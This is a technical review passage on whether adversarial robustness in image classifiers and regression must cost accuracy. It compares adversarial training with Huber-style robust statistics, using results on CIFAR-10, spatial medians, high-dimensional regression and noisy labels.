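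This bound shows only that a given classifier is vulnerable if many inputs lie near its decision boundary. It implies that robustness lowers accuracy if every nearly optimal classifier has many inputs near its boundary, because any robust classifier must then be less accurate. Bahmani's version for regression replaces the share of inputs near the boundary with the average squared change in the prediction within radius r. In general, robustness lowers accuracy when no nearly optimal predictor is smooth.

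Bahmani also warns against generalising from the models that theorists usually study, because most of them have a simple, often linear, predictor that is close to optimal. Applying the bound to photographs would require knowing how much of the data lies near the decision boundary of every highly accurate image classifier.

### Are image classes far apart?

A classifier can leave a wide margin around its boundary if the classes are far apart. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distances between classes in four image collections, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a simplified version of ImageNet with a few broad classes). For each training and test image, they found the closest training image of a different class in the ℓ∞ norm.

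| Collection | Radius r | 2r | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from test to training image |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 54 of the 255 steps in some colour value, while the usual attack can change each value by up to 8 steps. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images.

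If all possible inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that chooses the nearest class is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to attacks that move an input by at most r. Such an attack leaves the input within r of its own class and at least r from every other. Yang and colleagues concluded that current training methods cause the trade-off and that it isn't inherent. They supported this with experiments in which dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, improved the accuracy of some robust networks.

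However, the theorem requires the whole distribution to be separated, and the measurements cover only the images in each dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the distribution. They argue that close pairs must at least be rare, since none appear in the test sets.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two inputs with thousands of dimensions almost always differ a lot in at least one of them. In a sample of 50,000 observations from Tsipras and colleagues' model with 10,000 weak features, practically every pair from different classes would differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, while the separation theorem requires only 2r = 0.12. The sample would easily pass Yang and colleagues' test, although the distribution has an unavoidable accuracy loss of 5 points. The Gaussian distributions overlap, but no sample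 of realistic size contains two observations close enough to show the overlap.

The distance from a test image to the wrong classes must also be compared with its distance to the correct class. A picture of a cat may be far from every training picture of a dog but even farther from every training picture of a cat. A classifier that chooses the class of the nearest training picture would then mislabel the cat even without an attack.

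### Low-dimensional structure

Photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. Javanmard and Mehrabi cite estimates that CIFAR-10 images, with 3,072 pixel values each, vary in only about 35 independent ways, and that MNIST digits, with 784, vary in about 14. They studied whether this limited variation can reduce the conflict between accuracy and robustness.

In their model, a short list of hidden variables z determines both the label and a much longer input x. In the simplest version, x = Wz, where W is a matrix. The smallest singular value of W is the shortest distance the input can move when the hidden variables move by a distance of 1. If this value grows fast enough with the number of pixels, the Bayes classifier becomes nearly optimal under attack as well, and the accuracy cost disappears in the limit.

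Suppose that one hidden variable is added equally to all 3,072 numbers. Changing it by 1 moves the input by an ℓ2 distance of √3,072, or about 55. An attacker with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 can therefore shift the hidden variable by only 0.009.

The ℓ∞ norm gives much less protection. An ℓ∞ attacker can change all 3,072 numbers by r, which shifts the hidden variable by the full r regardless of the number of pixels. According to Bahmani's summary of the theorem, the smallest singular value has to outgrow r for an ℓ2 attacker and r√d for an ℓ∞ attacker. In this example, that singular value is √d, which outgrows any fixed r but not r√d. This fits the smaller costs measured in CIFAR-10's ℓ2 category, although the ℓ2 attacker's total budget there is also smaller.

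Javanmard and Mehrabi also fitted a statistical model with hidden variables to MNIST and generated new digits from it. The Bayes classifier for these digits can be calculated exactly. The difference between its standard and robust error shrank towards zero as the number of pixels increased relative to the number of hidden variables.

Even when there are few hidden variables, the theorem requires each of them to have a large effect on the pixels. If a variable predicts the label well but barely changes the image, an attacker can reverse it with a small change to the pixels, as with the second feature in the example based on Kumano's formula. If CIFAR-10 has 35 hidden variables, several of them could still be of this kind.

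### Classifiers that are too simple

The model class can also cause a loss of accuracy in the population limit, even if the distribution allows perfect robustness. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives an example in which each input coordinate equals the label, which is +1 or −1, with probability 0.51 and the opposite with probability 0.49.

The sum of 40,000 coordinates averages 800 in the direction of the correct label, with a standard deviation of 200, so its sign is almost always right. An attacker who changes each coordinate by up to 0.5 can shift the sum by 20,000, so a linear classifier that uses this sign fails. Sums of fewer coordinates are less vulnerable but also less accurate. The most robust unweighted sum uses a single coordinate and is right 51% of the time.

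A slightly more complex classifier avoids the problem by rounding every coordinate to the nearer of −1 and +1 before adding them up, which undoes any attack that changes each coordinate by less than 1. This classifier therefore becomes robust without losing accuracy, while the plain sums lose about 49 points, even with unlimited data. Rounding does not help in Tsipras and colleagues' model, because its weak features are continuous and an attacked value is also a normal value for the other class.

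Robustness can require much more added complexity than a rounding step. In another of Nakkiran's constructions, one coordinate gives the label but is easily altered, and the remaining coordinates determine the label only through a function that takes exponentially long to compute. An ordinary classifier can use the first coordinate. A robust classifier exists, but it has to rely on the remaining coordinates, so no practical network could compute it.

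If current image classifiers are too simple, as Nakkiran suggests, adversarial training should stop reducing accuracy once networks are sufficiently large and well designed. Some loss of accuracy will remain even in those networks if the distribution itself creates the conflict between accuracy and robustness, as Tsipras and colleagues suggest.

### How far the boundary moves

Morris and colleagues allowed every possible two-class classifier instead of restricting the model class. They proved a limit on how far the best robust classifier's boundary can be from the Bayes classifier's boundary. Within any bounded region, the distance is at most a constant times √r if the Bayes boundary may have corners, and a constant times r if it is smooth. The theorem assumes that the difference between the two class densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary.

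The example with a rare class fits the smooth case. Its boundary moves by 0.69r/(1 − r), which is roughly proportional to r when r is small.

Morris and colleagues describe the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues as a result about linear classifiers, but its 19δ bound covers classifiers of any kind. The two papers' theorems do not contradict each other, because the one by Tsipras and colleagues applies only when the radius is at least 2η, whereas Morris and colleagues show what happens for a given distribution as the radius shrinks towards zero.

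Distance between boundaries, which Morris and colleagues call geometric accuracy, is also different from standard accuracy. The accuracy cost depends on how much data lies between the two boundaries and how unevenly the classes are mixed there:

$$\text{cost}=\int_{D}\big|p_{+}(x)-p_{-}(x)\big|\,dx.$$

Here D is the region where the two classifiers disagree, and p₊ and p₋ are the class densities multiplied by the class shares.

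The two densities are nearly equal close to the Bayes boundary, so moving the boundary slightly usually lowers accuracy very little. In the rare-class example, a radius of 0.1 moves the boundary by 0.08 and lowers accuracy by about 0.04 percentage points. A radius of 0.5 moves the boundary nine times as far and lowers accuracy about 55 times as much.

In high dimensions, a small shift in the decision boundary can reduce accuracy much more. If the earlier classifier, which averages 10,000 weak features, has its boundary moved from an average of 0 to 0.03, the shift in the ℓ∞ norm is only 0.03, or 3% of one feature's standard deviation. But the classifier now mislabels half of the positive class, and its accuracy falls by 25 points.

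The constants in the theorem also depend on the dimension, and in the smooth case the constant is typically proportional to it. For CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the radius times the dimension is about 96, while each pixel value ranges only from 0 to 1. Unless the remaining factor in the constant is very small, the theorem places no useful limit on the boundary for images of this size.

### Which case photographs fall under

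Nobody knows the distribution of photographs, so no theorem can settle whether robustness must reduce accuracy on them. But experiments can test some of the assumptions behind the examples. The most important assumption in Tsipras and colleagues' model is that fragile features carry useful information about the label.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested this assumption with mislabelled pictures. For each training picture, they chose a new class at random, changed the pixels slightly until an ordinary network assigned the picture to that class, and labelled it accordingly. To a person, the collection looks like nearly unchanged photographs with random labels. A second network trained on it still labelled 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

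Some information from the stable features might have leaked into this collection, so a second version is more convincing. In it, all pictures of one class received the same wrong label, so anything a person would recognise in a picture pointed to the wrong answer. A network that had learned from those visible features would do worse than guessing on the test images, but the network trained on this version reached 43.7% accuracy. On Restricted ImageNet, networks trained on the first and second collections reached 87.9% and 64.4%, respectively.

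Small perturbations can carry patterns that help to classify unaltered photographs. Ordinary networks learn these patterns, and adversarial training discourages this, which plausibly explains at least part of the loss in accuracy.

The experiments don't measure how much fragile features add to what stable features already provide. In Tsipras and colleagues' model, a classifier that gives up the fragile features loses 5 points of accuracy because the stable feature is wrong 5% of the time. If the stable features of photographs always determined the class, the fragile ones would be redundant. Ilyas and colleagues describe a distribution in which ordinary training learns fragile features even though a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, and adversarial training finds that classifier.

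Human vision seems to show that stable features are sufficient, because people recognise objects in photographs and usually don't notice the perturbations that mislead networks. Nakkiran therefore rejects the idea that no robust image classifier exists.

Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than the best networks on some benchmarks, possibly because those networks use fragile features that people ignore. A robust classifier could then match human accuracy even if none could match the best ordinary network. The difference in accuracy between that robust classifier and the best ordinary network would be an accuracy cost.

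The argument from human vision also assumes that people are robust at the radii used in benchmarks. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on a small scale at radius 8/255. Their best CIFAR-10 network mislabelled 2,629 of 10,000 test images after an attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then tried to label the same altered images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 were invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network.

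The three people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 altered images correctly on average, about 25% lower than on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be about 90%. Three raters from the research team are too few for a precise estimate. The figure probably also overstates human robustness, because the attacks targeted the network, not the people.

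These results undermine the claim that the classes are far apart. The closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by 54 steps in some colour value, but changing each value by at most 8 steps can turn a horse into something that people call a deer. Pixel distances between images in a dataset are therefore a poor guide to how much a picture must change to look like another class.

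Invalid images limit the attainable robust accuracy, but they reduce standard accuracy only if some unaltered images of another class resemble them closely enough. For example, a classifier that has to call an altered horse a horse, even though it looks like a deer, may then start calling similar-looking real deer horses. The 2.3-point shortfall that remained after training on 500 million samples is compatible with such a conflict, but equally compatible with imperfect generated images or a network that is still too simple.

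*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) attributes the trade-off to the usual definition of robustness, which requires a classifier's output to stay the same everywhere within radius r of an input. It proposes a measure called SCORE, under which the output should instead change as the correct answer changes. Under this measure, the most accurate model is also the most robust when the distribution is known, although according to the paper some trade-off is likely to remain when training data is limited.

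Under that definition, adversarial training would not flatten the line in the earlier example of y = x, because the original line still predicts y correctly wherever an attacker moves x.

The new definition seems more sensible for an altered horse that now looks like a deer. In Tsipras and colleagues' model, however, it would count the Bayes classifier as robust, because an attacked input statistically resembles the other class. An attacker could still make that classifier give the wrong label for about 99% of inputs. The new definition removes the loss of accuracy by no longer requiring protection against such attacks, which is reasonable only if the perturbation has changed what the picture shows.

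## What high dimension does to both trade-offs

Lost efficiency could explain the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 only if it were far larger than in Huber's one-dimensional problem. Having millions of parameters to estimate might conceivably make the loss that large, but in the simplest high-dimensional problem, finding the centre of a cloud of points, the loss shrinks as the dimension grows.

### The spatial median

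The spatial median extends the ordinary median to d dimensions as the point with the smallest total ℓ2 distance to the data. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives its defining condition, which is that the unit vectors from the estimate to the observations sum to zero. Every observation therefore contributes a vector of the same length, however far away it is.

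Dhar and Chaudhuri, in *On Statistical Efficiency of Robust Estimators of Multivariate Location*, give a formula for its asymptotic variance. For Gaussian data with the same variance in every direction, its efficiency relative to the mean is

$$e_d=\frac{2}{d}\left(\frac{\Gamma\big((d+1)/2\big)}{\Gamma(d/2)}\right)^2\approx 1-\frac{1}{2d},$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, and the approximation holds for large d. The efficiency is 0.64 in one dimension, 0.79 in two, 0.85 in three and 0.9998 in 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 picture.

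The spatial median uses only the direction of each observation and ignores its distance. In one dimension this discards a lot of information, but in 3,072 dimensions nearly all Gaussian observations lie between 53 and 58 standard deviations from the centre, so their distances contain almost no information about where the centre is.

At the same time, protection against outliers gets worse as the dimension d grows. Suppose a share ε of the data lies very far away in one direction. These points pull the estimate towards them with total force ε. Once the estimate has moved a distance b, the good observations pull it back. But they are about √d away, so the move changes the direction of each one's pull by only about b/√d, and their combined force back is about (1 − ε)b/√d. The two forces balance at a bias of roughly b = ε√d/(1 − ε).

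The next table shows the bias, in standard deviations, for 5% contamination. The coordinatewise median, which takes the median of each coordinate separately, has an efficiency of 0.64 in every dimension.

| Dimensions | Efficiency of spatial median | Bias of spatial median | Bias of coordinatewise median |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.785 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.849 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
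| 10 | 0.951 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| 3,072 | 0.9998 | 2.92 | 3.66 |

The mean's sampling error on clean data, √(d/n), also grows with √d. In any large dimension, the spatial median's bias at 5% contamination exceeds that error once the sample has more than about 360 observations.

### What better estimators achieve

Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, worked out how much of this bias is avoidable. Up to constant factors, the smallest possible worst-case squared error for the centre of a Gaussian is

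$$\max\left(\frac{d}{n},\ \varepsilon^2\right).$$

The first term is the sampling error that exists even without contamination, and the second does not depend on the dimension. At 5% contamination, the second term exceeds the first only with more than 400 observations per dimension, or about 1.2 million observations in 3,072 dimensions. The coordinatewise median attains the best rate on clean data but not under contamination, where its bias adds a term of order dε².

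Tukey's median attains the optimal rate. It is the point with the greatest depth, where a point's depth is the smallest number of observations in any half-space that contains it. No known algorithm computes the median quickly in high dimensions.

*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) gave the first fast robust estimators whose error does not grow with the dimension. The problem is hard because bad observations need not look unusual. In 3,072 dimensions, a clump of bad points 55 standard deviations from the centre is no further out than the good points are, but if it makes up 5% of the data, it shifts the mean by 2.8 standard deviations.

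Their filter measures the spread of the data instead of individual distances. A small group of points can move the mean far only if many of them lie far out in the same direction, which increases the variance in that direction. The clump in the example raises this variance from 1 to about 147. The filter finds the direction with the largest variance, removes points that are extreme in that direction, and repeats until no direction has suspiciously large variance. It then returns the mean of the remaining points. The error is of order ε, up to a logarithmic factor.

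If the covariance is also unknown, the guarantee requires on the order of d²/ε² observations, or nearly four billion for 3,072 dimensions and 5% contamination. Heavier tails also increase the error. For data that have a bounded covariance but need not be Gaussian, *Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination* (Cherapanamjeri and Lee, 2024) gives the best possible error as on the order of √(d/n) + √ε for unit variances. At 5% contamination, the contamination term is then about 0.22 instead of 0.05, but it still does not grow with d. Some algorithms reach the best possible error in close to linear time.

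An estimator can even be robust in this sense without losing efficiency. Dalalyan and Minasyan (2020), in *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean*, studied a mean that repeatedly reweights the observations. Its worst-case error under contamination approaches the error of the ordinary mean on clean data if ε² log(1/ε) becomes small compared with d/n. (For unequal variances, an effective dimension replaces d.) Ignoring the logarithm, the number of bad observations has to be small compared with √(nd). With 50,000 observations, √(nd) is about 220 in one dimension and 12,400 in 3,072 dimensions, so 5% contamination, or 2,500 bad observations, is far too much in one dimension but tolerable in 3,072.

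High dimension therefore makes Huber's efficiency loss easier to avoid when estimating a centre, because the sampling error is already so large that protecting against outliers adds little to it.

### Few observations per coefficient

Regression behaves differently because error in estimating one coefficient disturbs the estimates of the others. Suppose a linear model has d coefficients, and d grows in proportion to the number of observations n. Classical theory instead holds d fixed, and the best loss function is then the one given by maximum likelihood. For errors with a double-exponential distribution, that loss is the sum of absolute residuals.

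Around 2012, Noureddine El Karoui, Derek Bean and colleagues found that maximum likelihood stops being the best choice when d/n, the number of coefficients per observation, is not small. Bean (2013), in *Advances in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, compared minimizing absolute residuals with least squares in simulations of 1,000 observations with double-exponential errors. With few coefficients, minimizing absolute residuals gave about 30% less squared error. This advantage disappears when d/n is about 0.3, and at 0.5 the squared error is about 16% higher than that of least squares, according to the group's equations.

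We can see why by fitting the model to all observations but one and predicting the one left out. The prediction error is the observation's own error plus the combined effect of the errors in all d coefficients. This combined effect is a sum of many small contributions, so it is approximately Gaussian, and it does not disappear as long as d/n stays fixed. The loss function has to suit the total error, which is closer to Gaussian than the original errors are. *Asymptotic behavior of unregularized and ridge-regularized high-dimensional robust regression estimators* (El Karoui, 2013) proved these results rigorously. *An equivalence between high dimensional Bayes optimal inference and M-estimation* (Advani and Ganguli) later derived the best loss functions in another way, by showing that the resulting M-estimators are equivalent to Bayesian inference.

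Donoho and Montanari replayed Huber's game in this setting. With F₀ again standing for the least informative distribution, the best clipping limit gives a worst-case variance per coefficient of

$$\frac{1}{I(F_0)-d/n}.$$

In Huber's original problem, the denominator was just I(F₀). The information available per coefficient is n/d times I(F₀). If this product is 1 or less, the errors in the coefficients amplify each other without limit, and the worst-case variance is infinite.

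| Observations per coefficient | Least squares, clean data | Best worst case at 5% contamination | Contamination that makes it infinite |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.1 | 11 | unlimited | 1.7% |
| 2 | 2 | 3.38 | 19.2% |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.68 | 46% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 | none |

Donoho and Montanari checked this with 500 observations and 250 coefficients, adding errors of size ±μ. At 5% contamination, the standard error stayed near 1.85 whether μ was 5 or 100. At 18.75% contamination, just below the critical share of 19.2%, it rose from 3.5 at μ = 5 to 37.9 at μ = 100. The theory predicts a maximum of about 11.7 at that level, but in a sample of 500, the share of bad observations exceeds the critical share by chance nearly four times in ten.

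Having few observations per coefficient also increases Huber's efficiency loss on clean data. With two observations per coefficient and clipping tuned for 5% contamination, the squared error on clean data is about 9% above that of least squares, compared with 4.7% in Huber's original problem. This weakens the earlier argument that the loss is too small to matter for classifiers. But more data removes the increase, because raising n/d returns the estimator to the classical case.

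### Adversarial regression with limited data

Theory for the same setting shows how much of the accuracy lost to adversarial training can be recovered with more data. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) studies d independent Gaussian features with variance 1 and an output that is a linear function of them plus Gaussian noise. The opponent may move each input by up to r in ℓ2 distance.

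In their main example, the signal and the noise have equal variance, which serves here as the unit for squared errors, and r is 0.5. Let S be the squared prediction error on unaltered inputs, and let T be the length of the fitted coefficient vector relative to the true one. An attack shifts the prediction by up to rT, so the worst-case squared error is

$$A=S+r^2T^2+2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,rT\sqrt{S}.$$

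Shorter coefficient vectors are less sensitive to attack. For a given length, the most accurate vector points in the same direction as the true one, so the best possible compromises multiply every true coefficient by the same factor a. This gives S = 1 + (1 − a)² and T = a.

| Factor a | Ordinary squared error S | Worst-case squared error A |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.9 | 1.01 | 1.93 |
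| 0.8 | 1.04 | 1.85 |
| 0.7 | 1.09 | 1.80 |
| 0.6 | 1.16 | 1.77 |
| 0.52 | 1.23 | 1.76 |

These numbers are points on the limiting curve that Javanmard and colleagues plot. No linear predictor can do better on both measures, whatever the algorithm or the amount of data. In the first steps along the curve, raising the ordinary error by 1% lowers the worst-case error by nearly 6%. The last step in the table raises the ordinary error by 6% and barely lowers the worst-case error.

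With a finite sample, the algorithm also has to estimate the coefficients. Javanmard and colleagues proved that the two errors then converge to values given by an optimisation over only five variables, even though the training problem has d unknowns. The next table compares least squares with adversarial training at r = 0.5. Each cell lists the ordinary error, then the worst-case error.

| Observations per coefficient | Least squares | Adversarial training |
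|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 2.00 / 4.10 | 1.42 / 2.31 |
| 5 | 1.25 / 2.56 | 1.28 / 1.94 |
| 10 | 1.11 / 2.28 | 1.25 / 1.84 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 / 2.05 | 1.23 / 1.76 |

With two observations per coefficient, adversarial training has lower error even on unaltered inputs, because shrinking the coefficients also reduces their sampling errors. With five, the two methods have about the same error on unaltered inputs. With ten, adversarial training's error on these inputs is 0.14 higher, and with unlimited data it is 0.23 higher.

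At ten observations per coefficient, adversarial training is only 0.02 above its own limit, whereas least squares is 0.11 above its limit. The adversarially trained model therefore has less estimation error, while an efficiency loss would give it more. It loses accuracy because the coefficients it estimates are the wrong ones for unaltered inputs.

This example also has a small Huber-type loss of efficiency. As in the earlier case of predicting a constant, the adversarial loss gives extra weight to the sign of each residual. At equal shrinkage, this makes the variance of the estimates about 1.4% higher than in ridge regression, which penalises the squared length of the coefficient vector. With ten observations per coefficient, the extra variance adds roughly 0.0005 to the ordinary error, while the shrinkage adds 0.23, more than 400 times as much.

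Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, reached a similar result by analyzing the training process itself, in a model where every step uses a new observation. For adversarial least squares, training behaves, up to constant factors, like ordinary least squares with an adaptive step size and an adaptive ridge penalty. If training converges, it reaches the solution of a ridge regression, so the penalty remains even with an unlimited supply of new data.

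### Useful features and vulnerable features

Shrinking all coefficients by the same factor makes a regression less accurate but doesn't change a linear classifier's predictions. The classifier uses only the sign of the weighted sum of the features, and halving every weight doesn't change that sign. Adversarial training therefore lowers a linear classifier's accuracy in the limit only if it changes the weights relative to each other.

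Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, worked out when this happens. In their model, the inputs are Gaussian, and the label depends on a weighted sum of the features, possibly with noise. The features come in blocks that may differ in variance, importance for the label, and how easily an attacker can change them. Tanner and colleagues call a feature useful if it is correlated with the label, and robust if the correlation survives the worst permitted attack.

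If all features are of one type, the ordinary errors of adversarial and standard training differ by at most a constant times d/n. As n/d grows, this cost vanishes as fast as Huber's extra variance does. The benefit of adversarial training vanishes too, because both methods converge to the same decision boundary and therefore to the same error under attack.

With two types of features, the cost can remain. Suppose half of the label's signal comes from features with variance 1 and the other half from features with variance 0.1, and there is no label noise. Ordinary training on unlimited data then makes no errors. Adversarial training against an attacker who can move all features equally multiplies each true weight by

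$$\frac{\psi}{\psi+\tau},$$

where ψ is the feature's variance and τ grows with the training radius. At τ = 0.1, the strong features keep 91% of their weight and the weak ones 50%. This turns the boundary by about 16 degrees, measured in units that give every feature the same variance, and the classifier mislabels 9% of unaltered inputs. If all the features had the same variance, their weights would shrink equally and the error would stay at zero for any τ.

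Kumano proved a similar result for adversarially trained transformers with unlimited data. Adversarial training does not reduce their standard accuracy if the robust weights are proportional to the Bayes classifier's. Otherwise, their standard error stays above the Bayes error by a fixed amount.

Tanner and colleagues also varied which features the training protects. In their two-block model, shifting protection towards the vulnerable features raises the error on unaltered inputs and reduces the number of correctly classified inputs that an attack can flip. For small attacks the reduction outweighs the increase, so the total error under attack falls. They found similar behaviour on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images.

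If the attacker mainly changes features that are irrelevant to the label, strong enough adversarial training makes the classifier ignore them without increasing its ordinary error. Robustness conflicts with accuracy when attacks act along directions that the label depends on. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on how the permitted perturbations line up with the useful features, and Huber's problem has no comparable dependence.

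Limited data also makes a classifier vulnerable, because fitting to a finite sample puts some weight on irrelevant directions, which an attacker can exploit without changing the correct label. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) studies these attacks, which become widespread in high dimensions. More data aligns the fitted weights better with the true ones, so it reduces this part of the vulnerability but not the part that comes from useful features.

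### From linear models to networks

It isn't obvious which number in a deep network corresponds to d, but using the parameter count gives the wrong prediction. The networks in Bartoldson and colleagues' fits had at least 6 million parameters, or 120 for each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Javanmard and colleagues found that when a linear model has more coefficients than observations, adversarial training at small and moderate radii improves ordinary accuracy, but adversarially trained networks lose ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10.

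The dimension could also be the number of independent ways in which the pictures vary, about 35 for CIFAR-10 by the estimate mentioned earlier. With more than 1,400 images per dimension, the linear models would be practically at their limit, and more images should hardly change the accuracy lost to adversarial training. But the measured loss in accuracy at radius 8/255 fell from 7.9 to 2.3 points with more images and larger networks.

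The linear models leave out feature learning, which could explain the difference. Their features are fixed in advance, and training only chooses the weights. A network also learns its features, and with more data or capacity it may find ones that are both useful and hard to perturb, like the rounded coordinates in Nakkiran's example. It may therefore recover accuracy that a linear classifier would lose permanently. The exact formulas give no estimate of how much of the remaining 2.3 points could be recovered this way.

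The linear results are more informative about the mechanism than about the size of the loss. The calculation combines sampling variance, the number of dimensions and the adversarial objective, so a large Huber-type efficiency loss could have appeared. In the regression example, that loss accounts for a fraction of a per cent of the cost. For Huber's account to hold for networks, something absent from the linear model would have to make the efficiency loss far larger in them.

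## Does protection against one threat protect against the other?

If one mechanism caused both losses, each method should also give some of the other's protection. An adversarially trained classifier should tolerate gross errors in its training data better than an ordinary one does, and a training method that tolerates gross errors should make a classifier harder to attack at test time.

### Wrong labels in the training data

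When the task is to predict a constant, adversarial training gives little protection against gross errors, because its ψ is unbounded. But in classification, the usual cross-entropy loss already limits the effect of a wrong label. In a linear classifier with two classes and a weight vector of length 1, a training point's margin is its distance from the boundary, with a minus sign if the classifier disagrees with the label. The gradient of the point's loss with respect to the weights has a size of 1/(1 + e^margin) times the length of the input. The first factor never exceeds 1, however negative the margin is.

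An ℓ2 attack of radius r lowers every margin by r. The next table shows the effect on the first factor for r = 1.

| Training point | Margin | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct label, easy | 4 | 0.018 | 0.047 |
| Correct label, near the boundary | 1 | 0.269 | 0.500 |
| Wrong label | −4 | 0.982 | 0.993 |

Adversarial training thus gives the wrongly labelled point slightly more weight, but it raises the weight of the easy points by a much larger proportion. It takes about 55 easy points to balance the wrongly labelled point in ordinary training and only 21 in adversarial training. This could make a classifier more resistant to wrong labels, though by strengthening the good observations instead of capping the influence of the bad ones. An input with enormous erroneous values would still have an enormous influence in either kind of training. This matters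 less for photographs, because pixel values have a fixed range.

In experiments, adversarial training does give networks some resistance to wrong labels. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels*, randomly changed 20% or 40% of the training labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10. By the end of training, ordinary networks had fitted both the correct and the wrong labels, and their test accuracy had fallen from an earlier peak. Adversarially trained networks fitted the wrong labels much less well, and their test accuracy fell little or not at all. On MNIST they were about as accurate as when trained on correct labels, but on CIFAR-10 the wrong labels still lowered their accuracy somewhat.

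Zhu and colleagues attribute this to smoothing. An ordinary network can learn a wrong label by assigning it to a tiny region around the mislabelled picture. Adversarial training requires the label to hold throughout a larger region, which is harder when perturbed versions of correctly labelled neighbours pull the network towards the right label. The protection therefore depends on having enough correctly labelled neighbours, whereas Huber's clipping limits an observation's influence according to its distance from the estimate.

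The protection can also be weak. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training images. An ordinary network fitted every label, while an adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. But about 8,100 of the 9,000 randomly labeled images would have received a wrong label, so the adversarially trained network still learned nearly nine in ten of the wrong labels.

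Resistance to wrong labels also differs between methods that are about equally robust to perturbations. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) compares Mądry and colleagues' method with TRADES on completely random labels. Mądry's method fails to converge, while TRADES reaches nearly 100% training accuracy. This is probably because TRADES applies the label only to the unaltered picture. A network can therefore become robust to perturbations without becoming resistant to wrong labels.

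Researchers who need both kinds of protection therefore extend adversarial training. *Nrat* reports that adversarial training typically performs worse as the share of wrong labels rises, and uses techniques from research on noisy labels to reduce this decline. *Outlier Robust Adversarial Training* (Hu and Yang, 2023) adds a rank-based loss to deal with outliers.

Adversarial training can even create label errors. A perturbed picture keeps the original's label, but the perturbation may have changed how likely that label is to be right (*Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, 2021). *Soften to Defend* (Li, 2024) connects memorising such labels with robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test pictures falls late in training. But wrong labels are not always harmful, and *NoiLin* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) suggests sometimes adding them on purpose.

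### Rare pictures with correct labels

One of Sanyal and colleagues' findings does resemble Huber's trade-off. Adversarially trained networks also fail to fit some rare but correctly labeled pictures, such as an unusual kind of cat. Clipping similarly treats distant good observations like errors. The test set contains similar rare pictures, so a network that fails to fit them in training loses standard accuracy.

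To find examples, Sanyal and colleagues looked for pairs of nearly identical training and test pictures that the robust network misclassified but an ordinary network classified correctly. They also measured self-influence, which is high if a network is likely to classify a picture correctly only when it trained on that picture. The training pictures that the robust network misclassified had higher self-influence than other pictures of the same class.

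In the same study, adversarial training at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 lowered a ResNet-50's standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.25% to 92.77%, and training at a radius of 1 lowered it to 81.62%. Accuracy on the training pictures fell by similar amounts, from 99.98% to 97.23% and 86.03%. The study doesn't measure how much of the drop comes from rare pictures. The part that does should shrink as the training set gains more examples of them, which may help explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 less when there is more data.

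### Giving hard examples less weight

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, found that adversarial training benefits from reducing the influence of difficult pictures. It would benefit little if it already worked like clipping. The researchers scored each CIFAR-10 training picture by how often a network misclassified its unaltered version during training, and compared the 10,000 hardest pictures with the 10,000 easiest.

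As the training radius rose from 0 to 8/255, the average error on the hard pictures grew substantially, while the error on the easy ones stayed small. Lee and colleagues use this error to approximate how much each picture influences the network. By that measure, adversarial training gives hard pictures more weight than ordinary training does.

The networks learned little of use from that extra weight. Ordinary training on the hard pictures alone gave 77.60% standard accuracy, almost the same as the 78.46% from the easy pictures alone. Adversarial training on the easy pictures gave 61.63% standard and 39.56% robust accuracy, but training on the hard ones gave 19.92% and 8.68%, when guessing would give 10%.

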